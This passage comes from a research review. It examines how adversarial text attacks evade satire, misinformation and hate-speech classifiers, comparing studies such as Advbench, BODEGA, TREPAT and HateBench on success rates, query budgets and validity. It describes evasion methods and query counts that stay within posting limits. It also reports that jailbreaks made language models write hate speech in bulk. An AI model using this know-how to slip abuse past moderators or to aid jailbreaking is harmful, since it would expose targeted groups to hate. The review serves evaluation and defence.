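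The researchers also didn't check with human readers whether the word changes were valid. This matters a great deal for satire because, as *Reverse-Engineering Satire* (2019) notes, changing one word is often enough to make a satirical headline sound serious. In an example from *Getting Serious about Humor* (2024), a person turned "obama takes surprise caller during weekly radio address" into plausible news by deleting "surprise". When tweets are labeled by source, a tweet from a satirical account still counts as satire after such a change, so a classifier that correctly stops calling it satire is marked wrong.

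### Confident mistakes

A platform may send a post to a human reviewer only when the classifier is unsure, so Glenski and colleagues also counted mistakes made with more than 90% confidence. The classifiers' confidence tended to fall on tweets with altered words, but often stayed close to 100% on tweets with altered characters, as it did on clean tweets. Reviewers who saw only the uncertain cases would therefore miss more of the mistakes caused by character changes than by word changes. Character changes also produced higher average error rates on the four-class task.

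Confident mistakes were less common in the four-class task than in the test with trustworthy news. In the trustworthy-news test, when classifiers trained entirely on word-perturbed tweets misclassified such tweets, they did so with high confidence 85.7% of the time. In the four-class task, the BERT and ELMo classifiers trained on half word-perturbed tweets still made many confident mistakes on clean tweets and on tweets with altered characters.

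The character ensemble and the combined ensemble did best across clean and altered tweets together, and they made few confident mistakes. When an ensemble's classifiers disagree, their average confidence falls, which gives a reviewer a reason to check the post. But the platform must run three to five classifiers on every post.

### Telling satire from fake news

*WISE*, published in December 2025, tested ten newer but fairly small language models, with about 4 million to 125 million parameters. The models had to separate 10,000 satirical Reddit titles from 10,000 labeled as misleading or manipulated content. The best model, MiniLM, was right 87.6% of the time, and the weakest was right 82.4% of the time. Many titles that the smaller models got wrong were also difficult for the larger ones, which the researchers take as a sign that the titles are ambiguous.

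Models with similar accuracy made different mistakes. RoBERTa, a version of BERT with improved training, scored 87.4%, almost the same as MiniLM. RoBERTa labelled about 8% of the satire as fake news and 17% of the fake news as satire, while MiniLM mislabelled 13% of the satire and 12% of the fake news. A platform that mainly wants to protect satirists might prefer RoBERTa, although its recall on fake news varied considerably between tests.

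*WISE* did not test altered titles, so its scores apply only to unaltered ones. It also split the titles at random instead of grouping them by source, so the scores don't show how well the models would handle an unfamiliar satirical site.

### Altered satire and language models in 2026

There seems to be no newer attack study on satire classifiers, apart from work on full articles such as those in the SATNews corpus. The closest is *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences* (Smădu, Buhnila and colleagues, 2026), a test on Romanian news sentences partly translated into English, German, French or Italian. Bilingual people often mix languages this way, so the aim was not to deceive a classifier. However, the most extreme version replaced half the words at random, which works much like a perturbation.

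The original sentences avoid much of the publisher problem because people labelled each one individually and general tags replaced the names of people, places and organisations. The models received instructions but no training examples. For each model, the table shows the average of the F1 scores for satirical and factual sentences, and the share of factual sentences misclassified as satire.

| Model | F1, original | F1, random words translated | F1, whole grammatical units translated | Factual sentences called satire, original | Factual sentences called satire, random words translated |
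|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 71.3 | 66.9 | 70.5 | 26–30% | 26–30% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 70.2 | 65.6 | 69.5 | 37.5% | 58.8% |
| RoLlama 3.1 8B | 61.6 | 44.7 | 56.7 | 51.2% | 82.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 49.9 | 31.1 | 41.9 | 76.3% | 97.9% |

Most of these models treated strange wording as a sign of satire. After the random changes, Gemma 3 27B labelled nearly every sentence as satire, so it missed almost no satire but was useless for recognising facts. GPT-5 mini was an exception, and its extra errors came from missing satire. If a platform exempts satire from its rules on false stories, an attacker could use strange wording to get a false story labelled as satire.

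Training on mixed-language sentences restored most of the lost performance. Gemma 3 27B reached 75.4 on altered sentences, slightly above the 74.3 it scored when trained and tested on ordinary Romanian. As with adversarial training, this shows resistance to the kinds of change the model was trained on. The instructions also named the languages mixed in the text, information that a platform's classifier would not have during an attack.

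Smădu and colleagues also asked people to check 715 altered versions of 50 sentences for quality, including whether they kept their meaning and original label. Of these, 391 passed. Only 17 of those had random words translated, so the changes that caused the largest drops in the table were also the least likely to be valid. GPT-5 mini scored 59.6 on the 391 approved sentences, close to its 60.1 on the 50 originals. GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger model in general, scored 58.3 on the approved sentences. It has no score for the originals, so it is unclear how much of its difficulty came from the mixed languages and how much from judging satire one sentence at a time.

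## The same attacks on hateful tweets and satirical news

It is hard to tell from separate studies whether satire classifiers withstand altered text better than hate-speech classifiers, because the studies use different alterations, classifiers and measures. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) compared the two more directly in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, running the same attacks against the same kind of classifier on abusive tweets and satirical news. One simple attack succeeded on 72% of the tweets and 4% of the news articles.

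### Two datasets from Advbench

Most earlier attack research used texts such as film reviews, which hardly anyone has a reason to disguise. Chen and colleagues therefore built Advbench, a collection of ten datasets of texts that people might want to get past a filter, including spam, fake reviews and leaked company information. They trained a BERT classifier on each dataset.

The abusive tweets come from HSOL (Hate Speech and Offensive Language), the lexicon-based dataset that Aggarwal and Zesch also used. Its makers sorted tweets into hate speech, offensive language and neither. Chen and colleagues merged the first two into a single "hate" label, which covers 83% of the tweets. Only 6% of all the tweets were originally labelled hate speech, so about 13 in 14 of those now labelled "hate" are offensive language. The results therefore mostly measure how well a classifier recognises altered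 swearing and insults.

SATNews contains about 183,000 satirical and verified news articles, 9% of them satire. McHardy and colleagues worried about publisher cues in this dataset. The articles average 703 words and the tweets 14, but Chen and colleagues cut every text off after 480 words.

Advbench counts satire as a kind of misinformation, so an attack on a satirical article succeeds when the classifier labels it as verified news.

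On unaltered text, the classifiers correctly labeled 95.7% of the tweets and 96.6% of the articles. It is unclear from the paper whether these scores come from the full datasets or from the balanced versions Chen and colleagues also made, which have equal numbers of each label. The scores would be less impressive on the full datasets, where always answering "hate" would be right 83% of the time and always answering "news" 91% of the time.

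### Success rates and queries

All the attacks were decision-based. Four (TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and SememePSO) replace words. DeepWordBug changes characters, and its "power" setting controls how heavily it edits. The average edit distance on HSOL was 9 at power 5 and 19 at power 25. Chen and colleagues built the remaining attack, ROCKET, from simple tricks that real users use. It combines character-level changes with added harmless text and needs no language model or thesaurus.

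| Attack | HSOL: success rate | HSOL: average queries | SATNews: success rate | SATNews: average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROCKET (rule-based) | 72.4% | 18.5 | 4.4% | 324 |
| DeepWordBug, power 25 | 85.4% | 21.7 | 1.9% | 431 |
| DeepWordBug, power 5 | 56.4% | 21.4 | 2.5% | 431 |
| SememePSO | 66.9% | 233 | 4.2% | 2,217 |
| BERT-Attack | 56.8% | 139 | 30.6% | 5,102 |
| TextFooler | 10.4% | 78 | 2.9% | 1,889 |
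| PWWS | 9.9% | 107 | 1.2% | 2,565 |

Every attack succeeded less often on the news articles than on the tweets, but the gap varied widely. The rule-based attack was 16 times as successful on tweets as on articles, and DeepWordBug at power 25 was 45 times as successful. For BERT-Attack, the ratio was less than two. Editing more heavily, by raising DeepWordBug's power from 5 to 25, added 29 percentage points to its success rate on the tweets (HSOL) and nothing on the articles (SATNews).

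A limit on submissions would make BERT-Attack's worrying 30.6% hard to achieve in practice. At 50 submissions a day, a user would need more than three months to send 5,102 queries about one article, but only an afternoon to send the 19 or so that the rule-based attack needed for a tweet.

### How many of the altered tweets were still abusive

These success rates include altered texts that have lost their meaning. To measure validity, Chen and colleagues had three people judge each of 100 pairs of original and altered texts per attack. A score of 2 meant the harmful meaning survived completely, 1 meant the altered text was ambiguous, and 0 meant nothing harmful was left. The researchers did this for toxic posts and fake reviews, because annotators could easily understand what counted as valid there, but not for satire.

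Multiplying the success rate by half the validity score gives a rough combined measure. For the rule-based attack, this is 72.4% × 1.98/2 = 71.7%.

| Attack on HSOL | Success rate | Validity (0–2) | Discounted success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROCKET (rule-based) | 72.4% | 1.98 | 71.7% |
| DeepWordBug, power 25 | 85.4% | 1.03 | 44.0% |
| DeepWordBug, power 5 | 56.4% | 1.45 | 40.9% |
| SememePSO | 66.9% | 0.69 | 23.1% |
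| BERT-Attack | 56.8% | 0.35 | 9.9% |
| PWWS | 9.9% | 0.94 | 4.7% |
| TextFooler | 10.4% | 0.87 | 4.5% |

The discount changes the ranking. DeepWordBug at power 25 flipped the most labels, but its edits often left people unsure whether a post was still abusive. The discount removes more than four-fifths of BERT-Attack's successes. Chen and colleagues suspect that BERT-Attack swaps in very uncommon words that destroy the original meaning.

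Linear scaling is a simplification because it counts each ambiguous text as half valid. An average of 1.03 could mean that nearly every text was ambiguous, or that about half were clearly abusive and half harmless. DeepWordBug's real success rate at power 25 is between 3% and 44% if only texts that scored 2 count as valid, and between 44% and 85% if ambiguous texts count as well. The other two main results are more certain. Whether or not ambiguous texts count, the rule-based attack's real success rate is at least 71% and BERT-Attack's is at most 20%. The validity scores also cover a second dataset, of Wikipedia comments, so they may not be exactly right for tweets.

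Most tweets altered by the rule-based attack would have been too long to post, a problem the validity score doesn't capture. Annotators could still find the insult, but the altered tweets differed from the originals by 1,083 characters on average, nearly all of it added text. Twitter allowed only 280 characters when the study came out, so the attack would suit a comment section better.

Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022), in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, also found that many apparently successful attacks were invalid. They attacked four classifiers with TextFooler and asked five people whether each altered text was still similar in meaning to the original. They then estimated a "real" success rate that counts only the texts that passed this check.

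| Texts | Success rate | Real success rate | Share of successes to discard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-speech tweets | 69.1% | 27.0% | 61% |
| Offensive tweets | 75.4% | 20.4% | 73% |
| Film reviews | 96.4% | 41.5% | 57% |
| Yelp reviews (much longer) | 90.5% | 7.2% | 92% |

Herel and colleagues conclude that researchers should discard up to 70% of the examples that such attacks generate, and their figures for Yelp reviews imply an even larger share. One cause is the program TextFooler uses to check whether a rewrite keeps the meaning. It rated "This movie is so good" and "This movie is so bad" as 0.90 similar, on a scale where 1 means identical, because words with opposite meanings tend to appear in the same contexts. With a new checker that Herel and colleagues trained on labelled texts, the real success rate on hate-speech tweets rose to 45.9%. A better checker can therefore make an attack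 more dangerous even though the attack flips slightly fewer labels.

The two studies' results for TextFooler are fairly close. Its validity score in Advbench, 0.87 out of 2, corresponds to 44% of successes surviving, compared with 39% for hate-speech tweets in the table. But the annotators answered different questions. A rewritten tweet may lose a detail, and so fail a test of similar meaning, but still be just as abusive.

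Chen and colleagues also tried a defence that looks for words that may have replaced more common ones and restores the likely originals. On HSOL it undid 85% of TextFooler's successes and 88% of those from PWWS, though these two attacks rarely produced valid abuse. It undid only 13% of the successes from the rule-based attack and 1% of those from DeepWordBug at power 25.

The success rates on SATNews can't be adjusted for validity in the same way. There is little reason to assume that BERT-Attack's validity is as low there as on toxic posts, which would reduce its success rate from 30.6% to about 5%. *Satirical News Detection and Analysis using Attention Mechanism and Linguistic Features*, the study that introduced the dataset, observes that satirical cues often appear in certain paragraphs rather than throughout an article. A single edit could therefore remove the joke or leave it intact,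 depending on which paragraph it changes.

### Text length and topic

The most obvious difference between the datasets is that an article is about 50 times as long as a tweet. Chen and colleagues ran the same decision-based attacks on all ten datasets in Advbench, so the others help to test whether length matters.

| Texts (dataset) | Average words | ROCKET | DeepWordBug, power 25 | BERT-Attack |
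|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive tweets (HSOL) | 14 | 72.4% | 85.4% | 56.8% |
| Sensitive company emails (EDENCE) | 22 | 84.5% | 79.9% | 90.3% |
| Sensitive company emails (FAS) | 28 | 82.0% | 77.6% | 92.4% |
| Toxic Wikipedia comments (Jigsaw2018) | 67 | 64.2% | 57.6% | 40.4% |
| Computer-generated reviews (CGFake) | 67 | 97.2% | 68.8% | 94.6% |
| Unverified beauty reviews (Amazon-LB) | 99 | 38.7% | 12.4% | 43.0% |
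| Spam (SpamAssassin) | 292 | 1.1% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| Spam (Enron) | 311 | 6.5% | 0.0% | 1.4% |
| Satire, hoaxes and propaganda (LUN) | 535 | 7.2% | 0.2% | 7.0% |
| Satirical news (SATNews) | 703 | 4.4% | 1.9% | 30.6% |

Text length predicts these results much better than topic does. The rule-based attack succeeded at least 64% of the time on every dataset that averaged under 70 words, whether the texts were insults, reviews or business emails. Its success rate never passed 7.2% on datasets that averaged more than 290 words, and half of those contain spam, which is unrelated to satire. The tweets and Wikipedia comments share a topic, but the attack succeeded somewhat less often on the comments, which are longer.

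A likely reason is that a short text gives the classifier few words to use. If a tweet's label depends mostly on one insult, disguising that insult may be enough to change the label. An article has hundreds of other words that still support the original label. A decision-based attack also gets no feedback until the label changes, so it can't identify which of many small changes are helping.

Part of the gap for the rule-based attack comes from how Chen and colleagues set it up. The text it added to a tweet was many times longer than the tweet, while the text it added to a full-length article was less than a tenth of the article's length. BERT also reads at most 512 tokens, so it may not have read text at the end of a long article. The attack's 4.4% is therefore not a fair measure of how as much dilution as the tweets received would affect satire.

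BERT-Attack does not fit the pattern. It succeeded on 30.6% of SATNews but at most 7.0% of each of the other three long datasets, even though it sent thousands of queries on those too.

### Long articles when the attacker sees a score

If length alone protected articles, they should resist other attacks too. Przybyła and colleagues tested similar text in their study of credibility classifiers, which introduced the BODEGA benchmark. The attacks had access to the classifier's score and an unlimited number of queries.

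BODEGA has four credibility tasks. The one closest to SATNews is recognising hyperpartisan news, or articles from strongly one-sided sources. These articles average 709 words and, like satire in SATNews, are labelled according to their publisher. The other tasks are finding propaganda in single sentences, checking claims against evidence from Wikipedia, and spotting rumours in Twitter threads.

The benchmark combines success and similarity in one number. For an original text *x* and an altered text *x′*,

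BODEGA score = confusion × semantic score × character score

Confusion is 1 if the verdict changed and 0 if it did not. A program called BLEURT estimates the semantic score, from 0 for unrelated meanings to 1 for the same meaning. The character score is 1 minus the ratio of the edit distance to the length of the longer text. For example, replacing "Despite" with "Given" in the propaganda sentence from the start of this report takes six edits in about 130 characters, so the character score is 0.95. The scores for all the attacked texts are then averaged.

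On this measure, long articles were among the easiest targets. Averaged over four classifiers, the best attack scored 0.56 on hyperpartisan news, 0.57 on fact-checking, 0.49 on propaganda and 0.25 on rumours. The character score slightly favours long texts, since the same edit is a smaller part of an article than of a sentence, but success rates were also high. Against BERT, TextFooler changed the classification of 92% of hyperpartisan articles and PWWS changed 82%. Without the classifier's scores, the same two attacks succeeded 2.9% and 1.2% of the time on SATNews.

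This comparison is imperfect because the classifiers were not equally good. BERT had an F1 of 0.75 on hyperpartisan news, so many articles may have been close to the threshold before anyone altered them. Even so, access to scores seems to help attacks a lot, on short texts as well as long ones. TextFooler succeeded on 69.1% of hate-speech tweets in the experiments by Herel and colleagues but on 10.4% of HSOL tweets in the decision-based test, although the two used different classifiers and tweets.

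Przybyła and colleagues also read the 20 highest-scoring altered texts from each task. In 13 of the 20 hyperpartisan articles, the edits changed the meaning of only a few unimportant sentences. The edits substantially changed the overall meaning of only one article, compared with eight of the 20 rumour threads. These were the best examples against the weakest classifier, so ordinary ones are probably worse. The results suggest that an article can keep its meaning after edits that would destroy the meaning of a short post, although the Yelp reviews show that longer texts can also lose their meaning.

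Larger models were not reliably more robust. The other classifiers included two versions of Gemma, an open language model from Google, with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters. On fact-checking, the best attack scored 27% higher against the 7-billion version than against BERT. On hyperpartisan news, the larger model was clearly more robust. When BERT-Attack tried to make correctly flagged articles pass as credible, it succeeded 95% of the time against BERT and 55% of the time against the larger Gemma, and it needed three times as many queries against Gemma. Both versions of Gemma are small by 2026 standards, so these results don't establish how well the largest current models would withstand the attacks.

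### What a limit of 50 queries changes

A platform would probably notice a user who submitted hundreds of versions of one article. In *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024) estimated that social networks allow between 10 and 100 posts a day and repeated the BODEGA tests with a limit of 50 queries per text. They compared older attacks with their own, TREPAT, which uses a language model to suggest rewordings. The table shows how often each attack changed BERT's classification. These rates include texts that BERT had misclassified before the attack, so they are not quite the usual attack success rates.

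| Texts | Average words | BERT-Attack, no limit | Average queries, no limit | BERT-Attack, 50 queries | TREPAT, 50 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda sentences | 24 | 70% | 80 | 35% | 56% |
| Claims with evidence | 41 | 77% | 147 | 31% | 64% |
| Rumour threads | 320 | 44% | 774 | 5% | 17% |
| Hyperpartisan articles | 709 | 96% | 648 | 0% | 30% |

BERT-Attack did best on the longest texts when it had unlimited queries, but with a limit of 50 it did not change the classification of any article. Length therefore seems to protect a text mainly because a successful edit takes more queries to find, rather than because the classifier handles long articles better.

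The protection is also incomplete. A simple version of TREPAT that uses whole rewordings changed the verdict on 30% of articles within the limit, and a more cautious version that applies small parts of them one at a time changed 18.5%. Przybyła and colleagues acknowledge that both versions still had access to the classifier's score, so an ordinary user who saw only "accepted" or "rejected" would probably do worse.

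Two linguists judged whether TREPAT or the strongest older attack better kept the meaning of the original texts. When they had a preference, they chose TREPAT in 64% to 75% of cases, depending on the task, and its advantage was largest for hyperpartisan articles. They only compared the two attacks, so we can't tell from their choices how many of the altered texts were valid. TREPAT may be less suited to hateful posts, because the language models often replaced crude or sensitive wording with euphemisms. A hateful tweet rewritten that way might no longer be hateful.

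The attacks' low success rates on SATNews apply to full articles. A satirical headline or one-line post lacks the protection of length, so its label could be as easy to flip as an abusive tweet's.

### Publisher cues and the class under attack

BERT-Attack succeeded 30.6% of the time on SATNews, compared with 7.0% on LUN, the other Advbench dataset with long news articles. Publisher cues might explain the difference, since length does not. All the unreliable articles in LUN come from three sources, one of them The Onion, and Chen and colleagues mixed the articles before splitting them into training and test sets. The classifier could therefore learn each publisher's habits, and it was right 99.2% of the time. In SATNews, the satirical sites in the test set do not appear in the training data, and the classifier was slightly less accurate.

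This would make sense if a publisher's habits run through a whole article, because replacing some of the words would leave many of those habits in place. The cruder rule-based attack added a mark of genuine news reporting, which rarely worked on either dataset. But two datasets are too few to confirm the explanation, and they also differ in topic and kinds of falsehood. Hyperpartisan news also has source labels, yet attacks with access to scores changed the classification of nearly all of it.

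Which class was attacked could matter more than either explanation. Chen and colleagues describe the attacker's goal as getting harmful content accepted, which suggests that they altered satire and abusive tweets, but they do not say that they left verified news and harmless tweets alone. If they attacked a sample of the full SATNews dataset, only about 9% of the articles would be satire. If every success of the rule-based attack also came from satire, its overall success rate of 4.4% would mean that about half of the satirical articles got through. In a sample with equal numbers of satirical and verified articles, the same overall rate would mean that about 9% of the satirical articles got through. The rate for HSOL would change much less, because 83% of its tweets are labelled "hate".

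An attack's success rate can depend on which class of text it targets. In BODEGA, Przybyła and colleagues ran every attack both on all texts and on only the non-credible ones that the classifier had correctly flagged. DeepWordBug changed BERT's prediction on 23% of all threads in the rumour task but on 56% of the correctly flagged rumours. On hyperpartisan news, its success rate fell from 29% of all articles to 20% of the flagged ones, while BERT-Attack's rate barely changed. A single success rate for both classes can therefore hide a classifier's weakness on the class that a platform most needs to catch.

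## Machine-written hate speech against hate-speech detectors

In the studies covered so far, people wrote the original hateful posts. A language model can write them in bulk, and an attack program can then disguise each one, so an organised campaign would need much less human work. In January 2025, *HateBench* tested hate-speech classifiers on machine-written text, first unaltered and then perturbed. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues) repeated and extended the tests in September 2026. Both studies call the classifiers "detectors".

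### Building and labelling the texts

*HateBench* prompted six language models to write about 34 groups, defined by religion, ethnicity, gender, disability and similar traits. The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI and four smaller open models (Vicuna, Baichuan2, Dolly2 and OPT). For each group there were six short prompts, three asking for something negative and three for something positive or neutral. Each model received every prompt once as written and twice inside a jailbreak, an instruction meant to switch off a model's safeguards. Running everything three times gave 11,016 responses.

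Three of the researchers labelled the responses using the United Nations definition of hate speech. Two read each response, and the third settled disagreements. After discarding 3,178 refusals, they had 3,641 hateful texts and 4,197 harmless ones. Agreement was 0.846 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect, but it ranged from 0.96 for GPT-4's text to 0.61 for OPT's. About 91% of the hateful texts came from jailbroken models.

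### Scores by generating model

The researchers tested eight detectors, including Google's Perspective, OpenAI's Moderation service, and TweetHate, a free model trained on 13 sets of labelled tweets. TweetHate had the highest overall F1, at 0.864. Moderation scored 0.852, Perspective 0.821 and the weakest detector 0.730. These figures average the F1 on hateful texts and the F1 on harmless ones.

| Who wrote the text | TweetHate | Moderation | Perspective |
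|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 0.731 | 0.726 | 0.715 |
| Dolly2 | 0.787 | 0.852 | 0.809 |
| Vicuna | 0.949 | 0.909 | 0.885 |
| Baichuan2 | 0.917 | 0.899 | 0.855 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.840 | 0.905 | 0.878 |
| GPT-4 | 0.824 | 0.658 | 0.621 |
| People (Reddit, Twitter and YouTube) | 0.742 | 0.632 | 0.679 |

All eight detectors scored lower on GPT-4's text than on GPT-3.5's, although TweetHate's score barely changed. *HateBench* concludes that detectors struggle to identify hate speech from newer models.

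For Perspective, at least, their figures suggest instead that the score fell because it flagged more harmless text, not because it missed more hate. It correctly passed 81.5% of GPT-3.5's harmless texts but only 46.3% of GPT-4's, wrongly flagging about 390 of GPT-4's 726. With that many false positives, its F1 of 0.621 implies that it caught about 98% of GPT-4's hateful texts, compared with about 94% of GPT-3.5's.

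Swearing explains much of this. The jailbreaks included instructions to use profanity, and 53% of GPT-4's harmless texts contained it, compared with 17% of GPT-3.5's. A detector that treats swearing as a sign of hate will therefore flag harmless texts, such as compliments that contain swear words.

The evidence that newer models are harder to moderate also comes from only two OpenAI models. Text from OPT, which Meta released in May 2022, was also among the hardest for these detectors, though its labels were the least reliable. Most detectors did worse on posts by people than on text from almost any of the models, so unaltered machine-written hate speech was not unusually hard to detect.

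### The simulated campaign

For the campaign, the researchers randomly chose 120 hateful texts that TweetHate, Moderation and Perspective had all flagged. They ran five attacks on each detector, all with access to the detector's score after every query. They also ran a version of TextFooler that could not change words naming a group.

The last column of the table shows the share of successful rewrites that people judged equally hateful towards the same group.

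| Attack | Success: Perspective | Success: Moderation | Success: TweetHate | Average queries | Equally hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug (characters) | 78.2% | 72.8% | 75.8% | 82–126 | 76–88% |
| TextBugger (characters and words) | 84.9% | 83.3% | 78.3% | 131–194 | 85–100% |
| PWWS (words) | 93.3% | 90.3% | 88.3% | 456–504 | 71–83% |
| TextFooler (words) | 96.6% | 97.4% | 97.5% | 207–329 | 73–93% |
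| TextFooler, group names protected | 85.2% | 95.5% | 95.2% | – | 95–100% |
| Paraphrase (sentences) | 82.4% | 93.9% | 83.3% | 11–19 | 35–44% |

TextFooler was the most successful attack on all three detectors, changing only 11% to 12% of the words. It succeeded far more often than in Chen and colleagues' tests, where it had no access to the detectors' scores.

Preventing TextFooler from replacing group names made it less successful but arguably more dangerous. Detectors rely heavily on these names, so an unrestricted attack often replaces them, and the result may no longer target anyone in particular. Against Perspective, 96.6% of the unrestricted rewrites succeeded and 73.3% of those were equally hateful, so 71% of all attacked texts evaded detection and stayed as hateful as before. With group names protected, that share was 81%.

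The paraphrasing attack needed far fewer queries but produced much less valid hate speech. The same calculation gives 29% to 42%, depending on the detector.

The attacks ranked differently on different automatic measures of text quality. TextFooler's rewrites scored 0.87 to 0.90 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1, and the paraphrases scored 0.54 to 0.59. But the paraphrases usually scored better on naturalness, measured by how predictable the words are to a language model, and DeepWordBug's misspellings scored worst. The human judgements are more informative, but the researchers made them themselves and covered only about 30 texts for each attack and detector.

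### What the replication reproduced

Becker and colleagues had to rewrite the code for building and scoring the dataset because the original researchers had not published it. On the original texts, their overall scores were close to the published ones. TweetHate scored 0.844 instead of 0.864, and Perspective 0.819 instead of 0.821. Part of the gap arises because the new figures are the F1 on hateful texts alone. By that formula, TweetHate's original score would have been 0.848. This change of formula may also explain some of the much larger drop that Becker and colleagues reported on posts by people.

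They also repeated the campaign on the same 120 texts, this time attacking omni-Moderation, because OpenAI had retired the earlier version of Moderation used in the first study. They then drew a new sample of 120 from the original dataset and a third sample from texts they had generated themselves. The table averages the success rates of the six attacks.

| Detector | *HateBench* | Same texts, 2026 | New sample, same dataset | Newly generated texts |
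|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 87% | 87% | 80% | 84% |
| Moderation (newer version from the second column on) | 89% | 85% | 83% | 87% |
| TweetHate | 86% | 87% | 82% | 83% |

For Perspective and TweetHate, eight of the 12 success rates on the same texts were within one percentage point of the original rates, and the largest difference was five points. The ranking of the attacks also changed little. Becker and colleagues could check only ten rewrites per attack and detector by hand. Excluding paraphrases, they judged 70% to 100% of these rewrites to be as hateful as the source texts, which roughly matches the first study.

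### Resampling and thresholds

On the new sample from the same dataset, success rates fell by an average of eight points against Perspective, five against TweetHate and two against Moderation. Becker and colleagues suspect that a mistake with thresholds made the first sample too easy to attack. The original researchers had selected texts that scored above 0.055 on Moderation, but counted an attack as successful once the score fell below 0.37. Six of the 120 texts scored below 0.37 before anyone altered them.

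This explanation is not very convincing. The published success rates against Moderation match whole numbers of texts only if the total is 114 (for example, 111 of 114 is 97.4%), so the calculation seems to have excluded those six. The mismatch also involved only Moderation, where success rates fell the least.

Becker and colleagues also noticed that jailbroken models wrote 83% of the texts in the first sample, but 95% of the eligible texts in the dataset. This difference may matter more, because these models tend to write more blatant abuse, which is probably harder to disguise. Chance could also have played a part, since with 120 texts and a success rate of 85%, the margin of error is about six points either way. All six attacks use the same texts, so an unusually easy sample would raise all six rates together.

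How to interpret any of these results depends heavily on the classifier's threshold. Suppose a perturbation lowers a text's score from 0.9 to 0.3. The attack succeeds if the threshold is 0.37 but fails if it is 0.055. A platform that used the lower threshold would block more altered hate speech, but usually with more false positives.

Some detectors are much more sensitive to the threshold than others. Becker and colleagues calculated F1 at every possible threshold and found that TweetHate's score hardly changed over a wide range. Perspective and omni-Moderation had a clear peak, so choosing the wrong threshold would lower their scores more. Two of the free detectors did well only within a narrow range. The researchers then scored each detector at its best threshold, which they had found using the same labelled texts. A platform does not know the right labels in advance, so it would probably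 do somewhat worse.

A threshold that gives the best overall score can still produce many errors for one group. With the new thresholds, all but one of the detectors wrongly flagged many harmless texts about gay people, including statements of pride. Becker and colleagues attributed this to their thresholds because the problem did not appear when they reran the analysis on the original results.

### Newer and safer models

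Becker and colleagues repeated the original prompts and jailbreaks on the same six models and added three newer ones: GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS from OpenAI, and Mistral-Instruct, a small open model with 7 billion parameters.

| Model | Hateful texts in the first study | Hateful texts in the replication |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1,079 | 455 |
| GPT-4 | 321 | 0 |
| GPT-5-nano | – | 0 |
| GPT-OSS | – | 0 |
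| Mistral-Instruct | – | 1,253 |

Each model gave 1,836 responses. The two known jailbreaks no longer worked on GPT-4, and only one still worked on GPT-3.5. These results don't show whether the safeguards would stop a new jailbreak. An attacker could also choose another model, such as Mistral-Instruct, which produced the most hateful text in the test.

The replication therefore can't show how well detectors would catch hate speech from the newer OpenAI models. Becker and colleagues say that detectors still perform worse on GPT-4 and GPT-5 than on GPT-3.5, but GPT-5-nano produced no hateful texts, so any weakness on its texts must come from false positives. The campaign did work on newly generated texts, with average success rates of 83% to 87%. But Mistral-Instruct produced only about a quarter of the hateful texts in that dataset, and the rest came from the same older models.

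The labels are also less reliable than in the first study, because most came from a language model, GPT-5-mini. Its labels matched people's on 87.6% of a sample of 900 responses, but people disagreed with roughly one in five of its "hateful" labels. Using GPT-5-mini could also favour omni-Moderation, since OpenAI developed both. On the newly generated texts, omni-Moderation had the best F1, 0.891, while TweetHate scored 0.824. On the original texts, which people had labelled, TweetHate was slightly ahead. Becker and colleagues think the shared developer probably explains omni-Moderation's lead.

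### Detectors that change without notice

Anyone can download TweetHate and run the same version years later. When Becker and colleagues attacked it again with PWWS and TextFooler, they got exactly the published success rates. A commercial service may change between studies, and researchers may have no way of knowing.

Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, report that Google's developers retrained Perspective without publishing a full list of changes or letting users choose a fixed version. They cite a 2023 study that rescored a well-known set of prompts. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49%.

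A change like this affects an attack success rate in several ways. If a new version flags fewer of the original texts, fewer are left to attack, and those may be the most blatant ones. If it gives every text a slightly lower score, the same attack will succeed more often at the old threshold, even if the detector ranks texts from harmless to hateful just as well. A success rate can also fall because the detector has become more robust. Without the old version, nobody can tell which of these caused a change in the rate. An old success rate therefore applies only to the detector version, threshold and set of texts used to measure it.

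Perspective probably did not change much between the two campaigns, since its success rates on the same texts were so similar, but Becker and colleagues could not confirm this.

Both versions of Moderation were tested on the same texts, so their results can be compared. Most attacks were slightly less successful against the newer version, omni-Moderation. The biggest drop, from 95.5% to 82.5%, was for TextFooler with group names protected, the attack that is best at keeping the text hateful. Unrestricted TextFooler's success rate rose from 97.4% to 99.1%, but it often changed the names of groups, so some of those texts may no longer have been hate speech. The newer version thus seems somewhat more robust, although DeepWordBug's misspellings still succeeded 71% of the time.

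The omni-Moderation version in these tests dates from September 2024, four months before the first study came out, so the improvement was not a response to that study. Becker and colleagues chose this fixed version so that others could repeat their work. Hartmann and colleagues point out that researchers who use the service's "latest" setting may get a different version each time.

As of October 2026, Perspective still runs, but only for existing users. Jigsaw, the Google unit behind it, stopped accepting requests for access or higher usage limits in February. Jigsaw will close the service after 31 December 2026 and won't help users move to another, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. Researchers can compare other detectors with those scores, but they can't use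 them to repeat an attack, which requires scores for newly altered texts.

### Account limits, user reports and human review

On a real platform, an account that keeps submitting similar posts may hit a limit or get banned. Users can report posts that a detector missed, and human moderators can remove them. Neither study included any of these safeguards, so an attack success rate of 97% does not mean that 97% of hateful posts would stay online.

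An account posting 50 times a day would need four to seven days to send the 207 to 329 queries TextFooler uses on a single text. *HateBench* also suggests watching for long runs of nearly identical submissions, which normal users rarely send.

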